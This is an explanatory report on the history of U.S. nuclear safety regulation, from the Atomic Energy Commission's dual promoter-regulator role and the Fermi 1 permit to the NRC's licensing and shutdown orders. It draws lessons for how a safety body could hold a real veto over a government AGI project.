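# Safety regulators of U.S. government nuclear programs, and what they show about a veto over a state AGI project

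## Nuclear programs, their regulators and the meaning of a veto

The United States government makes nuclear weapons, puts reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, and runs research reactors at its own laboratories. It also regulates nuclear power stations, which utilities may build and operate only with a license from a separate commission. Most of the government's own nuclear work needs no license, and since 1946 Congress and successive presidents have tried several other ways of keeping it safe. Their experience now interests some people outside the nuclear field who think the government may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, in a project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how anyone could stop such a project if it became too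 dangerous, and looks to the nuclear agencies for models.

### The family tree

All but one of today's agencies descend from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology. It allowed no private commercial use, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000). A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the technology to private companies. Under that act, the AEC continued to build weapons while also promoting the new industry and regulating its safety.

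Congress broke up the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in 1974, according to DOE (2025). The Act gave the power to license civilian reactors to a new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. It gave weapons production, research and the promotion of nuclear power to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which lasted two years before the Department of Energy (DOE) took over its work in 1977. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, now runs the weapons program.

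The warship reactor program, usually known as Naval Reactors, also began under the AEC and passed through ERDA to DOE. An executive order of 1982 confirmed it as a joint operation with the Navy. The exception is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which did not come from the AEC. Congress set it up in 1988 to oversee DOE's weapons sites from outside the department.

### What the government runs and what it licenses

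The entries below show the present division of labor by activity. Most come from *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), a brief for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

| Activity | Who runs it | Who gives permission |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors (94 in 2025) | Utilities | NRC, by license |
| Civilian research and test reactors | Universities, hospitals, laboratories | NRC, by license |
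| DOE research reactors, such as the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho | DOE and its contractors | DOE |
| Nuclear weapons plants | NNSA and its contractors | DOE, with advice from the DNFSB |
| Warship reactors | The Navy | Naval Reactors |
| Other military reactors | The armed services and their contractors | The Army, DOE or the NRC, depending on the project |

This arrangement rests on a few lines of statute. The United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful for any "person" to make, own or use a reactor without an NRC license. But the Atomic Energy Act's definition of a person excludes DOE and its contractors, as Ponangi and Lutz explain, and the Defense Department is also exempt when the President so designates. Another section of the Code, *Exclusions from license requirement*, exempts plants that contractors build or operate for the government's atomic agency,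 and military reactors that the President has authorized.

*Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts weapons research, manufacture and testing, reactors aboard government vessels, and reactors that DOE's main contractors operate for it on federal sites. The need for a license therefore depends on whom the reactor is for. A company that needs a license to sell electricity from a reactor may not need one to run a similar reactor for DOE on DOE's land.

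DOE regulates itself where no NRC license is required. Under a federal contracting rule, *Nuclear safety*, the department regulates the nuclear safety of its major facilities on its own statutory authority. It has written binding safety regulations, along with internal orders and technical standards. The 1974 split did not change this. DOE's *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Framework* (2012) describes the NRC's share as civilian regulation only, excluding defense nuclear facilities.

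Congress did, however, make some DOE facilities, including certain demonstration breeder reactors, subject to NRC licensing in the United States Code's *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*. The armed forces' radiobiology institute runs a small reactor under an ordinary NRC license, and the Air Force plans to get one for a reactor at its Eielson base in Alaska. The exemption is therefore a choice by Congress and presidents, since neither physics nor a site's military character rules out an outside license.

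Recently the boundary has been moving the other way. According to Camacho's *Officials defend expanded roles for DOE, Pentagon in licensing reactors* (2025), the NRC historically had exclusive authority to license civilian reactors. Executive orders in May 2025 gave DOE and the Pentagon a larger role, and DOE then became responsible for authorizing 11 projects from 10 private companies. By July 4, 2026, four privately developed test reactors had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, according to DOE's *FACT SHEET* (2026). A final NRC rule issued in October 2026 lets companies cite a DOE authorization when they later apply for a commercial license, but they must still explain how any changes to the design, site or safety assumptions meet NRC requirements.

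### Licenses, orders and recommendations

A regulator can say no in several legal forms, and the word "oversight" tends to blur them.

An activity that requires a license is illegal without one, and the applicant has to show that the license should be granted. The NRC may not issue a commercial license if, in its opinion, doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. A license can last forty years, with renewals after that.

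An order instructs someone who is already operating or otherwise under the regulator's jurisdiction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the NRC can begin a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a license by serving an order that states the alleged violations or potentially hazardous conditions. Orders can also require particular actions and impose fines, according to NRC's *Security Orders and Requirements*. To use an order, the regulator has to act first and needs a violation or hazard to allege.

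DOE must give the DNFSB access to its nuclear facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it has no obligation to accept them.

If a regulator does nothing for a year, a new reactor that needs its license stays off, but a running reactor that it can stop only by issuing an order keeps running. If a board can only make recommendations, the reactor may keep running even after the board makes one.

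### Why a government program is hard to regulate

When the NRC suspends a utility's license, the company loses money until it complies. That pressure is much weaker when the operator is a federal department. A fine would mostly move money from one government account to another. The head of the department and, in many arrangements, the head of the regulator owe their jobs to the same President, who may have ordered the program. The state can also exempt itself from regulation in advance, as the Atomic Energy Act does through its definition of "person".

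Secrecy excludes many of the people who would otherwise notice a problem. For civilian reactors, the NRC holds hearings and publishes its safety evaluations and decisions, so neighbors, rival experts and reporters can find fault with them. By contrast, the Army Nuclear Power Program built and operated eight reactors between 1957 and 1976, several for remote bases, without this public process. For each reactor, the operator sent a hazard report to the AEC, which reviewed it internally and gave administrative approval out of public view, on national security grounds. Ponangi and Lutz conclude that nobody formally regulated these reactors; the AEC permitted them to operate based on the hazard reports. The AEC's reviewers may have done careful work, but outsiders had little way to check.

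The people who run a defense program can also nearly always say that a pause helps an adversary, and the officials best placed to judge that claim usually work for the program or its customers. Officials have made the same argument about civilian electricity. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Walker attributes the urgency behind the 1954 act largely to the fear of falling behind other countries, since forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for reactors.

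Schedule pressure is no lighter now. The NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The president's May 2025 order also set a deadline for DOE's recent test reactors, telling the energy secretary to approve at least three by July 4, 2026. DOE therefore had to meet the deadline while also judging whether the reactors were safe to start. Still, some delays do harm security, so a regulator cannot simply dismiss the argument from delay.

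All of these difficulties would probably recur in a state AGI project, which is the main reason its would-be planners study nuclear history. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a program would be secret and hurried, and the government would own the hazard it was supposed to control. Few other American programs have combined those features with a risk of catastrophe, and the nuclear ones have left decades of statutes and accident reports, as well as working institutions to copy. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the DNFSB as a model for appointing an expert board, and the NRC as the closer precedent for giving such a board binding power. The comparison is limited because reactor engineers agree far more about what can go wrong with a reactor than AI researchers do about what can go wrong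 with AI.

### Four questions that define a veto

As used here, a body has a veto if it can forbid an activity to start or continue, and those running the activity cannot lawfully ignore its decision. Many bodies seem to have a veto on paper, and four questions help to determine whether they do. The examples given with the questions are invented.

Under a licensing rule, the law forbids an activity until a regulator agrees to it. If a laboratory may not start its reactor until a board signs a certificate, and the board is away for the summer, the reactor stays off until September. Delay by the board therefore holds up the program. But the rule controls only the start of the activity. If a danger appears in the tenth year of a forty-year license, the regulator has to be able to issue an order. A body meant to control the whole life of an activity therefore needs the power to issue orders as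 well as licenses.

*Who can overrule the body, and how hard is it?* Suppose a board forbids a test, and the energy secretary can reverse the decision only by a signed letter that reaches Congress thirty days beforehand. The secretary can still reverse it, but the letter shows who is responsible and leaves time to object. If a private telephone call is enough, the board has little more than a right to be consulted. Almost any veto can be circumvented, if only because Congress can change the law, so the useful measure is how slow, public and embarrassing that would be. Even for civilian licenses, the Code of Federal Regulations allows departures from license conditions during a national security emergency. The departure must be needed immediately to meet objectives that the national command authority (the President and the defense secretary) has designated through the NRC, and there must be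 no apparent way to meet them within the license conditions.

A veto may be of no use if the body that holds it needs the program's consent to get information. For example, an inspector who may halt any experiment on a site, but needs a pass from the site manager to enter, may never be able to use that power. Licensing eases this problem because the NRC can withhold a license until the applicant hands over the technical information that the NRC considers necessary. A body that relies on orders or recommendations has to find the hazard first. Even a legal right of access may not be enough. The DNFSB has one, but its chair complained to Congress in the summer of 2026 of being refused unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

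A regulator's veto depends on whether anyone can dismiss its members, leave their seats empty or cut its budget. Suppose a five-member board needs three members to vote. If three retire and the White House nominates nobody, the board loses its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act formally, even though no one has repealed its powers or overruled its decisions. Dismissing members is quicker and more visible. A budget cut can be the hardest to spot, because the board loses the engineers who review drawings but keeps its members and legal powers.

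The answers interact. For example, the effect of vacancies on a board depends on its powers. If the program needs a license, a board without a quorum cannot grant one, so new work stops unless the members have delegated the decision to staff. The program's leaders then have their own reason to want the seats filled. If the board can only issue orders, the program can carry on despite the vacancies, and a President who dislikes the board can greatly weaken it by leaving the seats empty.

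## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator, 1954 to 1974

From 1954 to 1974, no company could lawfully build or run a reactor in the United States without the AEC's permission. This gave the AEC a veto over civilian nuclear power, but Congress had also told it to create a nuclear power industry. Its record therefore shows how a veto works when the agency holding it wants to approve projects.

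### Why Congress gave one agency both jobs

Under the 1946 Act, the conflict between promoting and regulating atomic energy hardly arose, because the AEC owned every reactor. The President appointed five full-time commissioners to staggered five-year terms. They set policy, and a general manager ran daily operations. Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress usually passed whatever atomic legislation the committee recommended, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992).

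In June 1947 the AEC set up a panel of outside scientists, led by the physicist Edward Teller, to advise it on safety. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Teller thought that reactor engineers could not learn by trial and error, because a single error near a city might endanger everyone in it. The panel therefore asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse accident, and if they found a plausible one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. Friends of Teller's who were impatient for progress called the panel the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

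In July 1953 the AEC merged this panel with another that had advised on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which could only advise. The commissioners had also decided early on to judge for themselves how to weigh safety against the needs of the AEC's programs, without asking their safety advisers.

The 1954 Act called for regulating experimental and demonstration reactors, which at first meant every power reactor, as little as was consistent with public health and safety. It also required a company to get a construction permit before building a plant and, once the plant was built, an operating license before loading fuel.

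Some members of the Joint Committee had considered a separate regulator in 1954. They decided against it mainly because so few people understood reactors that two agencies competing for them might both have ended up short of staff. Harold Price, the lawyer who ran the AEC's licensing, and William Mitchell, its general counsel, developed the argument in 1956. They thought that good engineers would not want to join an office cut off from research, and that a regulator without daily contact with the AEC's laboratories would soon know less than the companies it regulated.

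The AEC also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write general rules. Price told the Joint Committee in 1956 that comprehensive standards would be fruitless until engineers had developed and proved particular types of reactor. The history of steam boilers supports his view. Industry had used boilers for about a century, and many had exploded, before American mechanical engineers adopted a standard safety code in 1915. Until reactors had a similar code, the AEC would have to judge each design separately, and it made sense for the reviewers to work near the people doing the experiments.

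The AEC also feared that regulation would stifle the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth. AEC officials did not think this fear made them careless, because they knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry too. This is probably the best argument for a single agency, since it gives the promoter a selfish reason to be careful. But officials may still give too little weight to an uncertain accident that could be years away when the delay to a favorite project is certain and immediate.

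David Toll, a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff, reviewed all these arguments in 1957. He found the case against a separate agency persuasive for the time being, but thought it would probably weaken once commercial nuclear power arrived.

### Where the regulators sat

The AEC created its first full-time group of safety reviewers in April 1955 and put them under Alfonso Tammaro, the assistant general manager for research and industrial development. Tammaro said he needed the extra responsibility "like I need a hole in the head". Within months the group had moved to Price's Division of Civilian Application, which processed license applications and also helped companies enter the nuclear business.

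In December 1957 the AEC replaced it with a Division of Licensing and Regulation, which had no promotional work. But the new division still reported to the general manager, who was also responsible for making weapons and developing reactors. Two years later the AEC added an assistant general manager for regulation and safety. The post formally raised the status of regulation, but it also put another layer of management between the regulators and the commissioners.

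Loren Olson, a commissioner who had earlier been the AEC's general counsel, wanted to take regulation away from the general manager. He argued that the general manager, who already had thirteen officers reporting to him, could not give regulation informed attention, and that officials with promotional duties should not in principle supervise regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that the change would duplicate staff and leave the commissioners to coordinate the regulatory and promotional sides themselves. The commissioners backed Olson, partly because they thought the Joint Committee might otherwise impose a change they liked less. In mid-March 1961 Price became director of regulation and began reporting directly to the commissioners.

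After 1961, regulators who disagreed with the reactor developers no longer had to go through the developers' boss, but their disputes still went to the five commissioners, whose duties included promoting atomic energy. The regulators also had no research laboratories of their own, so they depended on other parts of the AEC for most of their evidence.

### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to the AEC to build a reactor on Lake Erie at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The reactor, which became known as Fermi 1, would be about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC had already accepted the project into a program that gave private reactors free research help and waived the charges for nuclear fuel, so it was now reviewing a project that it sponsored.

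Fermi 1 was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes at least as much new fuel as it burns by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Engineers had little experience with fast breeders, and in November 1955 EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, had melted part of its core during a test. Under some conditions EBR-I had a positive temperature coefficient, meaning that as the core got hotter the chain reaction sped up and heated it further, whereas in a safe design the reaction slows down.

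The ACRS met on the application on June 3, 1956, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the AEC a letter dated June 6. The members had found no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but they had too little information to give assurance that it could run at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". They wanted an explanation of EBR-I's instability and better evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted. They also wanted the AEC to put much more effort into EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder not yet built. Even with that effort, they could not say whether the answers would come before the company planned to start the reactor, around 1959 or 1960.

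The members had agreed on the letter unanimously, though they disagreed about the odds. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the ACRS's group on fast reactors, was about 95 percent confident that research would settle the matter, and he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 percent. He thought that the ACRS should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the AEC decide what chance of an accident to accept. He also saw one serious safety argument against a license, the lack of a prototype. Brooks wrote that new technology always surprises its designers, and that many of the surprises come from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

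Price's staff accepted the ACRS's list of problems but were more hopeful about solving them. The company had promised to run many of the tests the committee wanted. The tests could go on during the years of construction, and the AEC could still refuse an operating license if they went badly. In early August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, which they issued on August 4 with the word "conditional" added. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before reasonable safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting for that assurance might delay a very important program. Thomas Murray voted no after McCullough confirmed that the ACRS had not changed its view.

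The AEC probably did not approach this vote with an open mind. The company had set its groundbreaking for August 8 before the ACRS met, and in June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend. But McCullough told his ACRS colleagues a week later that the AEC had tied the project to the research they had asked for, and that in his view it had not gone against their advice.

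### The letter and the 1957 law

The public first heard of the ACRS's doubts the day after Strauss appeared, when Murray read its conclusions to the same House subcommittee while asking for more money for breeder research. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, then asked for the whole letter. AEC officials considered it internal advice, and Price thought outsiders would misread it without knowing about the long discussions between the staff, the ACRS and the company. In July the AEC sent it to Anderson with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused.

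But Price had given the company a copy in mid-June, so the applicant had seen the safety advice while the AEC was withholding it from the state where the reactor would be built. When the commissioners learned of this in October, they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

Anderson wanted the law to establish the ACRS as a permanent body, require publication of its report on every power reactor, and require a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three changes. Its officials expected hearings to cause delay and warned that ACRS members would write less candidly if their reports were published. Anderson attached the changes to the Price-Anderson bill, which provided government insurance against reactor accidents. General Electric had testified that it would stop work on a reactor in Illinois if Congress did not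 approve the insurance. The AEC wanted the bill badly enough to accept the changes, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1957.

Representative Chet Holifield had wanted to go further. He proposed an amendment forbidding the AEC to license any reactor on which the ACRS reported adversely, which would have given the advisory committee a veto. The House rejected it overwhelmingly, so the AEC could still overrule the committee, but it now had to do so in public.

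The AEC had been partly right about candor. Ten to fifteen experts had to agree on the wording of each published letter, and Mazuzan and Walker found the letters rather bland and short of detail. Even so, most outsiders came to see the ACRS as the final technical authority on reactor safety, so the committee must have been awkward to ignore.

### Five years in court, and a loose plate

On August 31, 1956, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The agency agreed to the hearing but left the permit in force, so construction continued. The hearing ran from January to August 1957. There, some of the country's leading experts discussed fast reactor safety in public for the first time. The AEC declassified all or part of 58 of the 73 documents the unions had requested.

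In other ways the AEC made the unions' work harder. Price warned the AEC's consultants that they might be breaking conflict-of-interest law if they appeared voluntarily, and no nuclear expert testified voluntarily for the unions. Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract that promised the company up to $4.45 million in research and training help. The terms were standard and the negotiations had begun long before, but the AEC was now paying to support a project whose safety it was supposed to judge. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the double role "an invitation to schizophrenia".

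The AEC upheld its own permit in December 1958 and again, after objections, in May 1959. The unions went to court, and in June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled by two to one that the permit was illegal, because the AEC had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed this ruling on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could put off its definitive finding on safety until the operating license, since reactors were changing fast and engineers might solve existing problems during construction. The court did not consider whether Fermi 1 was safe, because Congress had left that question to the AEC.

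Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that a safety finding after construction came too late. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The AEC answered that the company had taken the financial risk knowingly and could not expect any favors. Brennan's reading has a practical advantage, because requiring every question to be answered before construction might have ruled out new types of reactor. But Douglas had identified a real weakness in two-step licensing, because refusing would have cost far more in 1961 than in 1956, even though the AEC had the same legal power to do so.

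The AEC eventually let Fermi 1 run. On October 5, 1966, a piece of zirconium plate came loose inside the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no significant radioactivity reached the surroundings. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

This accident is weaker evidence that the ACRS was right than opponents of nuclear power have often claimed. A positive temperature coefficient, which had worried the committee in 1956, did not cause the melt, and the melt was too small to test the containment building severely. The accident best supports Brooks's warning, since a loose plate is the sort of trivial detail he had in mind. A prototype might have revealed the problem, but only if it had contained the same plates.

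### How the AEC lost public trust

The Fermi 1 case damaged the AEC's reputation mainly among people who followed atomic policy. The AEC's troubles spread beyond that group in the early 1970s, as utilities ordered many more reactors and the environmental movement grew.

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that limited this review. Its licensing boards had to consider effects other than radiation only if someone raised them at the hearing, and for water pollution they could rely on certificates from other agencies. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger,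 decided not to appeal, and the agency had to redo many of its reviews.

The AEC had motives besides promotion. It had long held that its legal authority covered only radiation, and another appeals court had agreed in 1969. But the new law had changed that authority, and the AEC chose the interpretation of the law that would delay the fewest plants.

The next dispute was over the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors. If a large pipe breaks in one of them, the cooling water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt unless emergency pumps flood the core in time. Nobody had tested these emergency systems in a full-size reactor accident, so the AEC relied on computer models and small experiments. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core.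 The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971. When opponents of individual plants kept challenging the rules, it called a single national hearing.

The hearing ran from January 1972 into 1973, with about 125 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists helped lead the cross-examination. Some of the most damaging testimony came from engineers at the AEC's own Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Idaho test site, who said they doubted the computer models and thought the interim rules left too little margin. Members of the AEC's regulatory staff had raised similar doubts in internal memos.

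The hearing also showed that the AEC's reactor development division controlled the research and paid for nearly all of it. Its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor. Laboratory staff complained of cuts to work on water-cooled reactors and of pressure to keep quiet about unsolved problems. When regulators wanted an experiment that might delay reactors, they had to ask the division whose main job was to develop them.

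In 1973 a new AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. At the end of the year the AEC issued stricter rules, which among other changes lowered the highest temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The critics had wanted the rules to go further. Larger experiments later in the decade suggested that the approved calculations overestimated how hot the fuel would get. The dissenting engineers were therefore right that the AEC had too little evidence in 1972, although the emergency systems turned out to work better than many of them had feared.

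### Did the conflict of interest cause bad decisions?

Critics usually charge that the AEC approved reactors it should have refused because it wanted reactors built. The Fermi 1 permit is the best example. Walker judges that the AEC gave more weight to the prospect of an advanced plant that would show off its program than to the reservations of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC also gave most of its money and attention to weapons and promotion, and far less to regulation.

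A separate regulator might have issued the same permit in 1956. It would have had the same instruction to keep regulation to a minimum, drawn on the same few experts, and faced the same Joint Committee, whose Democratic majority thought the AEC was developing nuclear power too slowly and wanted it to build six pilot plants itself. The AEC's critics were also not neutral judges of safety. Anderson and Strauss had a long personal feud, and the unions wanted public bodies, rather than private utilities, to lead the development of atomic power. The AEC had issued two earlier permits, for water-cooled reactors, by the same procedure without uproar.

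The historians Mazuzan and Walker give a mixed verdict on the AEC. They conclude that its conduct in the Fermi 1 case suggested it was overzealous in promoting nuclear power, and that the case did much to start its credibility problem as a regulator. They also describe a staff who took the hazards seriously and wrote careful rules with the knowledge they had. In Walker's later account, the AEC considered promotion more immediate than safety, but not more important. Both historians worked for the AEC's successor, the NRC, though they say the NRC placed no restrictions on them.

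The effect of the conflict of interest on the AEC's technical judgments is therefore hard to prove, but its effect on evidence is much easier to see. Officials with an interest in the program decided who could read the ACRS's letter, discouraged experts from testifying for the unions, and chose which safety experiments to fund. They could do all this without approving a reactor they believed to be dangerous, but it made dangers harder to discover. It also led many outsiders, by the early 1970s, to doubt even the AEC's sound decisions, and in 1974 Congress passed the act that broke up the agency.

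## The 1974 split and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to refuse

Critics of the AEC had asked for years for a separate nuclear regulator. Congress created one in 1974, in a bill that was mostly about energy research.

### Why Congress split the AEC

President Richard Nixon's first plan, in 1971, would have kept the AEC as a single agency. It would have moved the policy and funding of the AEC's research, but little else, to a new Department of Natural Resources, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the Senate's bill. In June 1973 Nixon proposed dividing the agency. Its research and weapons work would go to ERDA, along with most other federal energy research, and its licensing work to a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission.

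Both proposals were part of a much larger and more controversial reorganization. That October, Arab oil producers began an embargo. On November 7 Nixon went on television and asked Congress to take up the ERDA proposal separately and pass it within the session. Administration witnesses urged the Senate committee to hurry, because they wanted ERDA to run a five-year, $10 billion program of energy research.

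Nixon had proposed a separate regulator more than three months before the embargo began, so the embargo better explains the hurry than the decision to create the regulator. Even so, the administration put energy research first. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file of memos recommending that President Ford sign the bill, the budget office listed consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and separating promotion from regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups", as its second.

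These groups wanted different things from it, since environmentalists thought the AEC too lenient and utilities thought it too slow. The average construction permit took 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history written for a nonprofit that promotes innovation in energy. The NRC's historians describe Nixon's request as a response to the energy crisis, meant to create an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably license them faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the first detailed history of the act's passage, follows the NRC and DOE into the early 1980s, when both survived efforts to dismantle them.

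The conflict of interest had more influence on what kind of regulator Congress created. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC's regulatory side, kept its organization, and transferred the sitting commissioners without a new Senate vote. The Senate committee found that the regulatory side had been "weak and undernourished". In 1969 it had received $9 million, or 3.8 percent of what the AEC spent on civilian reactors and their regulation combined. By 1974 its share had grown to 14 percent. It had about 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees and one small laboratory, while the AEC owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

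The committee therefore insisted that the new commission have its own research office, with guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories, so that regulators would not have to ask the reactor developers for experiments, a problem that had come out at the emergency cooling hearings. The committee also wanted penalties for nuclear firms' officers and employees who failed to report dangerous defects, and regular public reports of abnormal events at licensed plants.

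When the AEC closed in January 1975, about 6,320 of its employees went to ERDA and about 1,970 to the NRC. The budget office expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion in its first fiscal year and the NRC about $140 million. ERDA also inherited the laboratories and weapons plants, where contractors employed about 85,000 people. The NRC was still much smaller than ERDA, but the agency promoting nuclear development no longer supervised the regulator. The NRC's historians wrote that the commission was now the "final arbiter" of regulatory questions and that development priorities were less likely to override its judgment.

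### From construction permit to shutdown order

The traditional route to a new power reactor still has the AEC's two steps, a construction permit and then an operating license. Before the NRC grants a construction permit, its staff and the ACRS review the design, and the commission must hold a hearing even if nobody objects. Longstreth and colleagues want to abolish these mandatory hearings. The NRC reviews the finished design before it grants the operating license.

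Justice Douglas had warned in the Fermi 1 case that a regulator would find it hard to refuse this second permission, and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire illustrates the difficulty. Its owners applied for a construction permit in 1973 and eventually spent more than $6 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required every plant to have an evacuation plan for the surrounding ten miles, drawn up with state and local authorities. Part of Seabrook's zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor refused to take part because he thought nobody could evacuate the crowded beaches. In 1988 the NRC adopted a "realism rule", under which it assumed that state officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand, and it licensed Seabrook in 1990. New York State also refused to help plan an evacuation for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC gave Shoreham a low-power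 license, but the owner eventually agreed with the state not to run the plant.

The NRC has once refused an operating license for a plant that was almost ready. In January 1984, one of its licensing boards denied a license to the Byron plant in Illinois because the board lacked confidence in the quality of some contractors' work. The board reversed itself that October after more inspections and hearings.

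The NRC later added a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The applicant has to settle nearly all of the design before pouring concrete, so the NRC can refuse before the company has spent billions. In March 2026 the NRC finished a third licensing route, meant for advanced reactors and not tied to any one reactor technology.

Once a plant is running, the NRC relies on inspection. Its resident inspectors work full time at the plant and can watch the operators without asking the company for a report. The program was new at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and afterwards the NRC expanded it to at least two inspectors per site. The NRC also opened an office to study operating data from all plants. Malfunctions like the one at Three Mile Island had happened before, including at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had put the information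 together and passed it on.

If inspectors find a violation, the NRC can issue a formal notice, propose a fine, or both. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine to $100,000 per violation for each day it continues, and the maximum has since risen with inflation. The company can contest the fine. Industry spokesmen told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that most fines came from violations that utilities had reported themselves, while the NRC said that its inspectors, plant workers and anonymous callers had uncovered many of them. A fine is usually trivial for a large utility compared with the cost of an idle reactor, so it serves mainly as a public rebuke and a warning.

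The NRC's strongest power over a running plant is an order that takes effect at once, which the company must obey even while it contests it. The company can ask for a hearing before a licensing board, appeal to the commissioners, and then go to a federal court of appeals. Judges rarely question the NRC's engineering judgments. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that courts should generally be at their most deferential when the NRC makes scientific predictions within its area of expertise.

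Anyone can petition the NRC to shut down a running plant, but courts seldom review its decision not to act. A neighbor who thinks the commission has been too lenient and wants a license suspended therefore mostly depends on the commission itself, without the court hearing that a company can expect if it loses its license.

### Shutdowns for lack of assurance

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia, Maine Yankee, and FitzPatrick in New York. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed some of their safety-related pipes with a computer program that added up earthquake forces incorrectly. According to Devanney, in *without regard to economic and social*, the program calculated earthquake loads at between a sixth and a third of their correct values, and the order took about four gigawatts of power offline.

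In a December 1978 report, Beaver Valley's owner had mentioned a difference between computer programs but did not elaborate. The NRC learned of the actual error at a meeting with the company and Stone & Webster on March 8. Over the next few days, early results from a reanalysis of Beaver Valley's pipes showed its reviewers that several stresses were above the permitted limits. The NRC issued the order five days after the meeting.

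The NRC acted because nobody could any longer assure it that the plants would shut down safely in an earthquake. No pipe had broken, and the NRC did not have to show that one would. Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that the commission could instead have reduced the reactors' power, set up an earthquake watch or put more people on site. The NRC's chairman defended the order in a June 1979 letter to Representative John Dingell, and the commission held that none of these alternatives would have dealt with the problem.

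The order also put the burden of proof on the owners, who had to show cause why their plants should not stay closed. Kenneke's memo from the NRC's policy office, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, reported that the reanalysis was going much more slowly than planned. The delay kept the reactors shut down. An order like this works much like a license, because the operator has to satisfy the regulator before restarting.

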